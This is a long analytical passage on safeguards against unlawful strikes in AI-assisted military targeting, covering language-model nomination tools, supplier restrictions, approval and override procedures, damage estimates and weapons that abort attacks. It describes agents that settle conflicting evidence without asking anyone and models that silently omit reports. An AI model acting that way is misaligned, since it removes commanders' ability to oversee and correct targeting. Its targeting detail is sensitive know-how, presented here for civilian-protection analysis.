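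An AI model can also fail to refuse when it should. An unlawful attack may reach the model as a series of routine tasks, such as translating a message, matching a name to an address and converting coordinates, none of which gives it a reason to refuse. The model can check only the request it receives, and the facts it would need to refuse accurately are usually elsewhere. Giving it more context about the operation helps only if that context is true, and the context comes from the person who wants the answer.

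When a model refuses a request, staff can rephrase it or send it to another company's model, and in a hurry they probably will. The tool should log the refusal, show the reason and send the case to somebody who knows the operation. It should also ensure that the model declines openly. A summary that silently leaves out a report is worse than no summary, because the reader will assume it is complete.

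A safer use for these models is to search a target's file for contradictions, old dates and missing evidence. Staff would lose a few minutes checking a false alarm, and they would be no worse off if the model missed a contradiction, provided they still looked for problems themselves.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) sees a deeper problem with agents, which are models that plan their own steps and operate other software. Suppose a drone's video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message requests fuel for eight trucks. An agent can decide how to reconcile these reports, or send another sensor to look, without asking anyone, so it has already chosen which evidence counts by the time an officer sees the result. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles where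 lives are at stake.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone with this, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Human analysts have always filtered what commanders see, but commanders can question analysts and hold them responsible. Davidovic's argument is strongest for agents that discard the original reports, and weaker if the tool keeps them and marks every point where the agent resolved a conflict between them. Even then, a reviewer with five minutes per target will rarely open the reports.

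### What suppliers allow

The companies that supply these models also restrict their use by contract. Several have loosened general bans. According to Buzatu, OpenAI removed its explicit prohibition on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge against weapons and certain surveillance uses in 2025. By 2026 the argument was about narrower exclusions.

In a public statement in February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the company would not support the use of its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The company would support other military work, including on classified networks.

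The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any such limits. In its January strategy, it called for contracts that permit "any lawful use". A spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. When Anthropic kept its exclusions, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

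OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The company says its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that it continues to operate its own safety software. It excluded use of the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it published allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

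Where a model runs affects what its supplier can enforce. A supplier that runs the model in its own cloud can monitor use and correct faults, but users lose access if the connection fails. A model on a drone keeps working without a connection, but the supplier may never learn what it did.

None of these exclusions would stop a mistaken nomination. If a tool proposed a school and an officer approved it, the attack would involve neither domestic surveillance nor an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier knows too little about an operation to judge a particular attack. But a contract for "any lawful use" adds no check, because it leaves the force to decide what is lawful. A planner who relies on such a model should find out in advance whether the supplier can withdraw it during an operation, and keep the no-strike and evidence-age checks in software that works without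 the model.

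## Checks in command-and-control systems

A nomination tool can flag a truck as a probable rocket launcher, but somebody still has to approve the attack, assign a weapon and issue the order. The people and software that do this make up the command-and-control system. It is usually the earliest place where the target, weapon, timing, expected civilian harm and military purpose can be considered together, and a proportionality check needs all of them. It also includes somebody with the authority to refuse, postpone or change the attack. If a force can run only one thorough check, it should probably put it here.

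The main weakness is that headquarters staff know the target only through other people's reports. The Decoder reports that US staff reviewed the building at Minab several times, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Sen. Kaine (2026) says the building, a school, was on "lists of verified targets". An approver needs to see the evidence for calling a target "verified".

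### How an approval works

The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* describes lawyers' work in the headquarters that runs an air campaign. One legal team serves the whole headquarters. It advises the strategy division on long-range plans and helps the combat plans division prepare target lists and the daily air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. It also advises the combat operations division, which runs the current fighting, on dynamic targets. Paralegals may help identify problems, but only judge advocates, the US forces' military lawyers, may give legal advice.

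Suppose the launcher from the earlier example has parked 30 metres from a farmhouse. The adviser considers whether the data on the target are sufficient and accurate, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow the attack, and whether friendly troops are at risk. This includes finding out who saw the rockets and when, and whether the drone has kept the truck in view since. The wording of the answers also matters, because an intelligence officer's "probable" may mean something weaker than an operations officer's. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that the military's work to standardise such terms did not meet the intent of its own plan.

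The rules of engagement often determine who decides as well as what is allowed. For example, they might let the air operations centre attack any launcher in open country but reserve launchers near houses for a more senior commander. The US Air Force therefore gives the legal adviser a significant role in ensuring that the right authority has approved the attack. Advisers also recommend changes when the rules no longer suit the fighting, which can give commanders more freedom. Jones reports in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* that after Vietnam, US lawyers often had to tell commanders that something they had assumed was illegal was lawful.

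Next, the staff match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm. If the estimate is too high, they try another weapon, aim point or time. The target engagement authority then hears the advice and decides.

At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, everyone who had to approve a strike held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other. The commander authorised the strike when every paddle was green. An official quoted in the Lieber Institute article said this sometimes took seconds. The paddles made it hard to overlook an objection, but a green paddle does not record which facts its holder relied on, and it stays green if somebody later changes the weapon. Software could improve on this by linking each approval to the facts it relied on and turning it red when one of them changes.

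### Building a damage estimate

The US method for estimating collateral damage has five levels, and staff stop at the earliest one that shows a low enough risk. They confirm the target and look for civilian or protected objects nearby. They then draw a circle around the aim point, sized to allow for the weapon's effects and likely error. If a civilian building lies inside the circle, they try a smaller weapon, a different fuze or another direction of attack. If people are still at risk, they estimate the casualties from the number who usually occupy that kind of building by day or night.

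Suppose a ship's missile endangers people within 60 metres of where it lands, the staff allow for an error of 10 metres, and a farmhouse is well inside the 70-metre circle. The staff expect three people at home by day and eight by night, and they expect the blast to kill or injure half of them. The estimate is therefore 1.5 casualties by day and four by night. A commander who may approve attacks with up to two estimated casualties could approve this one for 4 p.m., but would have to refer it to a higher commander if it were delayed until 9 p.m.

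That limit only determines who may decide. Proportionality also depends on the target's military value, so an attack below the limit can still be disproportionate and one above it may be lawful. Software that labels every attack under the limit "proportionate" would be wrong, and would encourage the commander to skip the judgement the law requires of him.

Now suppose an aircraft can drop a small bomb that endangers people within 15 metres, with an allowance of 5 metres for error. The farmhouse is 10 metres outside this 20-metre radius. If the truck moves towards the house at walking pace, it uses up that margin in about seven seconds. The software should store the margin with the approval and suspend the approval if the truck moves more than 10 metres towards the house.

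A damage estimate is no longer valid if anyone changes the weapon, fuze, aim point or direction of attack, if the attack is delayed to a time when more people are present, or if civilians arrive. New information about a building can also invalidate it, such as a report that a farmhouse now serves as a clinic. The person who makes the estimate should list these conditions, because the person who later substitutes a weapon may not know which ones the estimate depended on.

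The US method for estimating collateral damage does not account for secondary explosions, which nobody can predict consistently. Yet a truck full of rockets may do more damage than the bomb that hits it. Typical occupancy figures miss unusual gatherings, such as a wedding or a family sheltering relatives. An estimate of zero civilian casualties therefore also needs a current check of the site.

The estimate also depends on the identification of the target, so a low estimate is not evidence that the target is correct. If staff in the Minab case made an estimate from the outdated record, they would presumably have treated the school building as part of the base and counted no one in it as a civilian.

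### When software chooses the weapon

Automated pairing ranks many combinations of target and weapon, which can save a lot of time. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* describes an exercise in which the US Army used AI to find potential targets in satellite images and send the data to artillery in "tens of seconds", compared with tens of minutes by the usual process. A person still approved each order before it reached the guns.

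Software of this kind is now used in real campaigns. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 21 targets an hour. It is unclear from this whether Grok helped to choose the weapons or did something more routine.

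A ranking formula creates a legal difficulty because choosing the weapon is one of the precautions the law requires, and the formula partly determines that choice before any officer sees the options. Suppose the ship's missile could hit the truck in four minutes, with an estimated 1.5 civilian casualties, and the aircraft's bomb could hit it in 11 minutes, with an estimated 0.1. If the software ranks by speed, the missile comes first. If it adds a penalty of five minutes for each expected casualty, both options score 11.5, and with any smaller penalty the missile still ranks first. Whoever sets the penalty has decided, perhaps without realising it, how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid one expected casualty.

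That trade-off is better left to a person. The software can apply the fixed rules by removing every weapon that is out of range, that the rules of engagement forbid, or that a weapons review has barred from use near houses. It can then show the remaining options side by side, with their times and damage estimates. If the officer does not pick the least harmful option, the software should prompt the officer to explain why it was not feasible. "The truck is about to leave" may be a good reason if the drone's video supports it.

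If a unit offers a strike through a marketplace without revealing its weapon, the software should exclude the offer until it has a damage estimate. It must not treat the missing estimate as zero.

The software should also consider several targets together. Suppose there is a second launcher in an empty field and only one small bomb. If the software uses the bomb in the field, the missile has to hit the truck by the farmhouse, with an estimated 1.5 casualties. Swapping the weapons reduces the estimated total to 0.1. An officer who approves the attacks one by one might never notice the better assignment, since each pairing of weapon and target may look like the best one available at the time.

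Automated pairing also makes late substitutions easy. If the aircraft turns back for fuel, the software can immediately offer the missile in place of the bomb the officer approved. Any substitution should go back to the officer for approval with a new estimate, unless he has already approved that weapon for that target and time.

### Objections to relying on headquarters

General Mike Murray, who then ran the US Army's modernisation command, told Breaking Defense that commanders in a future war would not have "30 seconds to stand around a mapboard" with their lawyer. His concern is reasonable. According to the Lieber Institute article, about 85 percent of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State since 2014 have been dynamic, and advisers often acknowledged serious gaps in the intelligence on them.

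A headquarters can do much of the slow work in advance. The U.S. Air Force expects its advisers to anticipate the problems that time-sensitive targets will raise. They could agree in the morning what evidence would identify a launcher and which weapons may be used near houses, leaving only a few facts to check when a launcher appears. Staff can also work in parallel. Five two-minute reviews take ten minutes in sequence but two if they all start together, although the damage estimate still has to wait for the choice of weapon.

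Weapons that defend a base against incoming missiles may have to fire without a person approving each shot. Murray would allow this against uncrewed targets but wants a person involved in any decision to use lethal force against people. Even defensive use carries risks. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three US and British pilots.

The target at Minab could not move, so it did not require a hurried strike. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of CNN's report, describes senior Pentagon officials pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Staff updated the records of mobile, high-priority targets such as missile launchers first, and some lower-priority records were still a decade old when the bombing started. That order made military sense, but commanders could have held back the fixed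 targets until someone had rechecked them.

Concentrating checks in a headquarters also creates a single point of failure. An enemy can bomb it or jam its links, and one faulty database can mislead everyone inside. A second headquarters with its own staff and a current copy of the lists would keep the checks running if the first were bombed. Jamming requires a rule, set in advance, for what a cut-off unit may do. The commander might let it attack only clearly military equipment far from civilians, and otherwise only defend itself. Neither measure helps with a faulty database, which both headquarters probably share. Catching its errors requires evidence from another source, such as a new image.

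Secrecy can hide evidence from the person who has to judge it. CNN's sources told Cohen that the Pentagon and CENTCOM had increasingly used classification to restrict even basic planning details that the services normally shared. A force can clear at least one adviser in each headquarters to see everything relevant to a target. If that is impossible, the unit that holds the secret could answer the approver's precise questions, such as whether two reports come from the same informant, without naming the informant. But if nobody with authority over the attack can test the evidence, the approver should treat it as missing.

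Allies may have different legal duties. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, works through a fictional war in which one state has joined Additional Protocol I and the other has not. Among real allies, Britain has joined the treaty, but holds that its presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has not joined, but accepts a similar presumption as customary law and frames it as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement.

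A coalition headquarters can handle differences in national rules by giving each country a representative who can block the use of that country's forces or data. The software must send each pairing of a target with a weapon to the right representative for approval, because replacing a US missile with a French one changes whose rules apply. This will delay or prevent some attacks, but a fast approval is of little use if the French crew isn't allowed to act on it.

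The reviewer works for the commander whose plan he reviews, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Advisers Jones interviewed stressed the importance of "getting along" with commanders, and during the 1991 Gulf War an air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a personality clash. The Lieber Institute article also describes an adviser in Afghanistan who made it "crystal clear" that a strike should not go ahead because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander ignored him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians.

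Moving the lawyer out of the command would reduce his commander's pressure on him, but it would also make him easier to ignore. A better arrangement is to keep him there and give him a direct line to a lawyer at the next headquarters. If he objects, the software should send the case to that lawyer automatically, so that he does not have to risk his commander's goodwill by reporting it himself.

### Warn, refer or block

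To decide whether a check should block an attack, refer it to a senior officer or only warn staff, a force can compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed violations. Suppose a check raises 100 alarms in a day and 95 are correct. Blocking then stops 95 unlawful attacks and delays five lawful ones, which most commanders could accept. If only 20 alarms are correct, blocking delays 80 lawful attacks. Referring all 100, at ten minutes each, takes almost 17 hours of senior officers' time. Warnings are the least disruptive, but if tired staff dismiss half of them at random, about ten of the 20 unlawful attacks go ahead.

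The table lists a suggested response for each kind of problem. A case is doubtful when the check may be wrong about the facts, for example because the target's location is uncertain.

| Problem | Clear case | Doubtful case | Who may let the attack proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legally protected site at the aim point | Block | Refer and hold fire | Nobody while the protection applies; staff may correct a wrong entry if a second officer agrees |
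| A restriction based only on policy | Block | Refer | The commander who issued it, or a superior |
| Essential evidence has expired | Block | Refer | Anyone authorised to verify the target, once there is new evidence |
| No valid damage estimate | Block | Refer | The approver, after staff make a new estimate |
| Estimate above the commander's limit | Refer | Refer | The commander with the higher limit |
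| The legal adviser objects | Refer and hold fire | Warn and discuss | The next higher commander in a clear case; the engagement authority in a doubtful one |
| Sources conflict about what the target is | Refer | Warn, and show both reports | The engagement authority, after giving reasons |

A referral has to go to someone who can add information or authority. If an overloaded major refers a target to an equally overloaded colonel who sees the same screen, the colonel will probably approve it because the major did not reject it. The software should therefore include in each referral the disputed fact and the time left to resolve it. If nobody answers in time, the attack should remain on hold.

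### Overriding a check

A force should make it easy to override software that recommends an attack and difficult to override software that advises caution. The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require personnel to train to question, override or disengage military AI, according to Just Security, which is a safeguard against software that wrongly recommends an attack. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders overrode software that had advised caution.

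Requiring senior approval did not provide enough protection at Minab. Harici reports that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, but senior commanders allegedly ignored the warnings. An officer under pressure to produce targets is badly placed to judge whether old data are good enough. Nobody should be able to override a warning about a target he nominated, or any warning if his superiors judge him by how many targets he delivers. The weapon crew and the pairing software should not have this power either. It belongs with the engagement authority or, if he is responsible for the target list, with the next commander up.

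A commander can show that a check relied on a wrong fact, or lift a restriction that only policy imposed, but cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by overriding a check. The screen should therefore distinguish "the law forbids this" from "current orders forbid this" and "nobody knows enough yet". For a fixed target on a planned list, the system should not allow an override for expired evidence, since the staff can get a new image. For a fleeting target, the commander might proceed without the routine update if he has fresher evidence from another source.

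When someone overrides a warning, the record should include the warning exactly as they saw it, the evidence they relied on instead, and why waiting was not feasible. "Expediency", the motive CNN's sources gave for Minab, would not be enough because it contains no fact about the target. An acceptable entry might read: "Database image from 2019. Drone saw four launchers in the yard at 06:10. They are expected to leave by 07:00." A reviewer could later check each of those statements.

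Each override should cover only one target, even if 200 targets carry the same warning. At five minutes each, those decisions would take almost 17 hours, and a commander who can't spare that time can drop the lower-priority targets from the first day. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, one of several on military AI that Just Security reviews, would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement "or class of engagements". The second option is far weaker because one commander could answer for hundreds of targets at once.

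The software should immediately notify the legal adviser, the next headquarters and the analysts responsible for the outdated record. It should also show the override to every later node, including the weapon crew, so that nobody mistakes the target for one that passed every check. If the attack harms civilians, a review should start automatically. Cohen reports that by early July, more than four months after the Minab strike, the military had still not ordered the usual third-stage intelligence review. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Meanwhile, according to the sources, CENTCOM restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes.

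### US staffing since 2025

These procedures require staff, and the United States has cut many of the relevant posts. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. Just Security, citing research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, reports that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024 and that many had become part of the targeting process. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the effort has since been cut and that most commands have at most one adviser. The military refilled "a handful" of the lost CENTCOM posts for the Iran campaign.

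A letter from the Office of Sen. Luján (2026) says that the Pentagon removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Their removal probably matters more for a legality check than the loss of staff who investigate strikes afterwards, because the specialists could have questioned a target while there was still time to change it.

The 90 percent figure comes from former staff, not an official count, but the DoD Office of Inspector General confirms the general picture. It found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress then stalled or reversed. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for a shared database on civilian harm, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. The Army also stopped funding instructors for "red teams", independent groups that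 challenge a plan's assumptions and help prevent mistaken identification. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy disagreed that he needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff disputed several findings.

The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also dismissed the military's top lawyers. In 2025 about 600 military lawyers went to work for the Justice Department as immigration judges, and dozens more later served as temporary federal prosecutors, according to Government Executive (2026). Dismissals at the top may make junior advisers less willing to object, and each lawyer on loan leaves one fewer to staff a headquarters' legal desk day and night. Nobody has shown, however, that this left a particular operations centre without a lawyer. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding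 the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) urges Congress to protect the lawyers from political pressure and keep them on military work.

Some of the remaining work may pass to software. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian protection centre cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. An assistant could find old records quickly, but a person would still have to resolve any contradictions it found.

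In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula doubts that procedures built for fighting insurgents would suit the pace and scale of a war with China. He may be right that specialists could not study every target in such a war. That is a reason to automate the simple comparisons and save the specialists for targets near civilians, but it does not explain why a command would need only one specialist.

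The Senate's defence bill would require that commanders be able to supervise and stop an AI system's use of force, and would create a repository of AI failures. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to software for target selection and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security notes that the proposals do not specify how much time or information a person needs for a meaningful review, and do little about the pace of operations.

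*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) covers what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. For command-and-control systems, the most revealing answers would be how many targets each engagement authority approved per hour, how many warnings commanders overrode, and how often a legal adviser's objection stopped an attack.

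## Checks at the weapon

A check at the weapon can catch changes that occur after an attack is approved. A headquarters might approve the attack on the launcher beside the farmhouse at 15:50, and the missile might arrive at 16:00. If a school bus stops at the farm at 15:58, only the weapon and the people controlling it can still prevent the harm. A check at the weapon is also difficult to bypass, because it applies however the order arrived. In the earlier example of 20 sensors, five headquarters and 30 weapons, all 3,000 possible chains end at one of the 30 weapons. They are all supposed to pass through one of the five headquarters too, but an ally could radio coordinates directly to a gun crew, or software could substitute a missile after the approval.

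A weapon gets its best view of a target when it has almost no time left to change course. Suppose a missile flies at 250 metres a second towards a building with a red cross five metres wide on its roof. If its camera covers 10 degrees with 640 pixels, the cross is about six pixels wide at three kilometres, which may be too small for software to recognise. At one kilometre it is 18 pixels wide, but the missile is four seconds from impact. Turning at twice the acceleration of gravity, the missile needs about three of those seconds to shift its point of impact by 100 metres.

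### Weapons that can refuse

The best-known design is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in a 2007 report for the US Army and in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out, and it blocks any lethal act that breaks a coded constraint. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

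Programmers give the governor two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking a cemetery. Obligations state when the mission calls for force. The governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and meets at least one obligation. It then searches the available weapons and aim points for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable civilian harm, and withholds fire if it finds none. An unforeseen situation will often end in a refusal because no obligation covers it. But if the programmers forget a prohibition, an attack that meets an obligation can still go ahead.

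Arkin argued that such a robot could eventually behave better than soldiers, because it doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait where a frightened soldier might shoot, and it would not act out of revenge. He and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulation where a drone held fire on fighters gathered in a cemetery, as a real US drone crew had done in Afghanistan in 2006. The simulation gave the software the crucial facts, including that the place was a cemetery, so it tested whether the software could apply rules to those facts, which is much easier than establishing them from a moving aircraft.

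In 2018, the military ethicist Jai Galliott and the defence scientist Jason Scholz, both working in Australia, made a narrower proposal, which they called "minimally-just" AI. A weapon would recognise some of the things that nobody may attack, such as a building with a red cross or a person surrendering, and abort. People would still choose the target, and the weapon would not be expected to work out whom it may attack.

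A check in the missile can call off an attack but can't choose a new target, so even mediocre software should do some good. But a missile that turns away still has to come down somewhere, and crews who rely on the software to detect hospitals may check less carefully themselves. If it catches 90 percent of marked hospitals, crews would have to make ten times as many mistakes to cancel the benefit, but only twice as many if it catches half, perhaps because of bad weather.

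Galliott and Scholz presented an argument but no tested weapon. The closest thing to a working version is Athena AI, which Scholz's research centre supported in its early development, but Athena alerts an operator and does not stop a weapon. The best-documented later use of the ethical governor is in health care, where Arkin's group adapted it for a robot meant to step in when relations between Parkinson's patients and their carers become strained.

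### From the Harpy to the SPICE-250

Some existing weapons already perform part of target verification. Sari uses two Israeli examples to show how the machine's share can grow.

Before launch, operators program the Harpy to fly to a defined area. It circles there, compares any radar emission it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives at a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. This prevents it from striking a place only because a radar was transmitting there a minute earlier. But the abort does not test whether the attack is lawful, because an enemy radar usually remains a lawful target when it is silent. Its crew can escape the Harpy by switching it off.

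The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera. Before the strike, its software is trained to recognize a type of target, which it then searches for as the bomb approaches. In standard use, the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer lets the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another. The company has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

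Sari then imagines a similar weapon with more freedom. It searches an area for two types of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose locations are unknown. The table compares this weapon with the Harpy, using Sari's four parts of verification.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which types of vehicle are lawful targets |
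| Information gathering | The weapon detects radar emissions in its area | The weapon searches its area by camera for several types of target |
| Reliability assessment | It compares each emission with the library, to a level of confidence people have set | It compares each object with learned appearances, to a level of confidence people have set |
| Individuation | It confirms the target by the emission that puts it in the category, then strikes at once | It classifies, ranks and chooses objects, tracks the chosen one and confirms the match before striking |

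People are responsible for the same row in both columns, but the machine's work in the other rows is harder for the second weapon. It has to rely on appearance, which is a weaker proxy for legal status than a radar's emission. It must also track the chosen vehicle until it strikes, or it could hit a different one.

Sari is also concerned about software that learns. If the software can adjust its own target profiles or confidence threshold, it no longer only applies a legal decision made by people, and may begin to remake it. A force can prevent this by locking the profiles after its lawyers review them and treating any later change as a new version that needs another review.

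### Proportionality after launch

Sari argues that when a weapon searches for its own target, the proportionality rule starts to apply only once the weapon has selected something to hit. The people who planned the attack remain responsible for complying with the rule, and he sees three ways they can do so.

The weapon can send its data back to a person, who makes the judgement. This keeps the decision with someone who can understand the situation, but it slows the attack and needs a working link and enough people. If 50 weapons each find a target within the same ten minutes, and each decision takes one minute, the force needs five officers who do nothing else, and more if the requests arrive close together.

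Designers can instead automate the judgement, although Sari considers that beyond current AI. A simpler version would let a commander set a limit in advance, such as no more than two visible people near a launcher. The weapon would then only count people, and the commander would have made the judgement about a hypothetical launcher. The limit may be too high for a launcher that has run out of rockets and too low for one that is about to fire at a town. The count also leaves out anyone indoors.

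Alternatively, the weapon can break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands much less of the software, which never has to weigh lives against military advantage, but it also makes the weapon far less useful. Civilian objects are even harder to avoid than civilians, because almost any target outside a desert or the open sea has a house, a parked car or a crop nearby. An enemy who learns the rule can also protect a launcher by parking it beside a farmhouse, which puts the family inside at greater risk.

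A sensible combination would have the weapon delay its attack when it detects civilians, send its images to an officer if it has a link, and abort if no answer arrives in time. The weapon could then attack near civilians only after a person had looked at the scene, and software would not make the judgement if the link were lost.

The duty to choose the least harmful of several similar targets may also apply after launch. Whoever writes the weapon's ranking formula then makes part of that choice, as with software that pairs weapons and targets.

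### Missiles and loitering munitions

A missile that steers only to coordinates cannot reassess its target, so the last chance to check the target itself is before launch. If the missile is fired from 100 kilometres away and flies at 250 metres a second, the crew's information is at least six minutes and 40 seconds old at impact. A person can walk more than 500 metres in that time. The missile's software can still run the simple local checks, comparing the coordinates with a stored no-strike list and preventing the launch if the approval has expired.

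HARM, a US missile that homes in on radars, can sense its target, but its short flight gives it little opportunity to look for another. Crews fire this type of missile at a radar they have already chosen, and its seeker only improves the aim. The Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles in search of a target before diving into it. According to a comparison that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours and has a range of more than 300 miles.

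A loitering munition with a camera has more time for a final check as well. If it approaches at 50 metres a second, it has 20 seconds left at one kilometre, compared with the missile's four. It can also climb away and look again, so a false alarm matters much less because a doubtful sign delays the attack instead of ending it.

A loitering munition may strike more than two hours after launch, so the legal assessment made at launch may be out of date. Sari cites the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, who argues that planners can settle proportionality in advance only when the weapon does not loiter and attacks a planned target. A force that uses loitering munitions near civilians should therefore require a fresh check immediately before the dive, using the munition's ability to observe the target again.

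### Limits on area and time

Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon can hit by mistake. Suppose a weapon wrongly matches one in 1,000 civilian vehicles to its target profile, its errors are independent, and there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre. A square search area 10 kilometres on each side contains 500 of them, so the chance of at least one false match is about 39 percent. If each side is two kilometres, the area contains 20 vehicles and the chance falls to about 2 percent.

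The risk also grows with time as more traffic enters the area. If 20 more vehicles enter the small area every hour, the weapon encounters about 70 in two and a half hours, and the chance of a false match rises to nearly 7 percent. A commander who cannot improve the software can reduce the risk by setting a smaller search area or sending the weapon later, when better intelligence shows where to look.

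Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares this kind of advance permission to the instructions patients leave for doctors in case they can no longer decide for themselves. People would study a weapon's behaviour in simulations and trials, then agree on its future actions while they still had time to think. The comparison also suggests a weakness, because such instructions are only as good as the predictions they are based on.

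An area limit also depends on accurate positioning. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, a weapon could leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside. An inertial system, which calculates position from the weapon's own movements, is immune to such signals but drifts. If it may be wrong by one kilometre after an hour, a permitted area 10 kilometres wide should shrink by one kilometre on each side, to eight. If the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than the expected drift, the software should treat the weapon as outside the area.

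### Recall links and jamming

A recall link lets a person stop the weapon after launch. This would have mattered for the school bus, because the drone's operator could see the bus and the missile might not recognise it. But an enemy can jam the link, so designers have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal.

A weapon can be set to continue after launch unless someone orders it to stop, or to stop unless someone renews its permission. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 attacks should stop after launch, and that the communication link fails at random in a fifth of attacks. If the weapons continue by default, four of those 20 attacks go ahead. If they stop by default, none of the 20 go ahead, but 196 of the 980 lawful attacks are stopped as well.

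If every weapon stops when it loses contact, an enemy can protect a whole area with one jammer. A force could set what a weapon does by default when it loses contact before launch, according to the target and place, as it would for a unit cut off from its headquarters. The weapon should report this setting so that nobody assumes a recall is possible when it is not.

Recall also stops being useful shortly before impact. The ship's missile in the earlier example endangers people within 60 metres. If it can turn at twice the force of gravity, an order given two seconds before impact moves the point of impact by only about 40 metres, which may shift the blast from the launcher to the farmhouse. Planners need to calculate the last moment when an abort would help and choose an empty place where the missile can come down. If the route has no such place, the force cannot count recall as a safeguard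 for that attack.

### Fake signs, missing context and lost attacks

An enemy who knows that missiles turn away from red crosses can paint one on an ammunition depot. International law forbids this and treats the worst abuses of the emblem as war crimes, but any prosecution would come years after the false emblem had protected the depot.

If a weapon detects a hospital sign that may be false, it should hold off and report the sign so that a person can decide whether it is genuine. If the headquarters has good evidence that the sign is false, it can issue an exception for that one building, with an expiry time. Crews should not be able to switch off sign recognition for a whole mission, because one fake would then expose every real hospital. A real hospital that the enemy misuses for attacks loses its protection only after a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply, so the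 law may require a pause anyway. The fastest missiles cannot pause, so someone has to decide whether the building is protected before launch.

The objection that a weapon lacks context is harder to answer. Sari points out that a weapon's sensors and processors are far more limited than those available to a headquarters. The missile's camera may show a truck and a farmhouse, but not that the truck's crew surrendered an hour ago or that the launcher is empty. A final look might not have helped at Minab either, where the mistake was apparently in the target records. A check at the weapon is therefore most useful for facts that can change after approval and that a camera or receiver can detect.

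A false refusal can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that survives may fire on a town. Suppose crews mistakenly aim five of every 1,000 attacks at marked hospitals, and the software recognises 90 percent of the markings but also wrongly detects one in 2 percent of the other attacks. It stops four or five attacks on hospitals and about 20 lawful ones. If one of those 20 targets later kills ten people, the refusals lead to ten deaths and prevent about 135, assuming 30 deaths for each hospital, the lower toll at Kunduz.

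If crews make that mistake only one-tenth as often, the check saves about 14 lives for the same ten lost, which is a small net gain. Whether a weapon should refuse depends heavily on how often crews aim at marked sites, which a force can estimate from its own records. On some weapons the check is not worth having. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft without an operator's input during the engagement. An incoming missile has no protected status, so a check would bring almost no benefit, and a false refusal would endanger the ship.

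### Directive 3000.09

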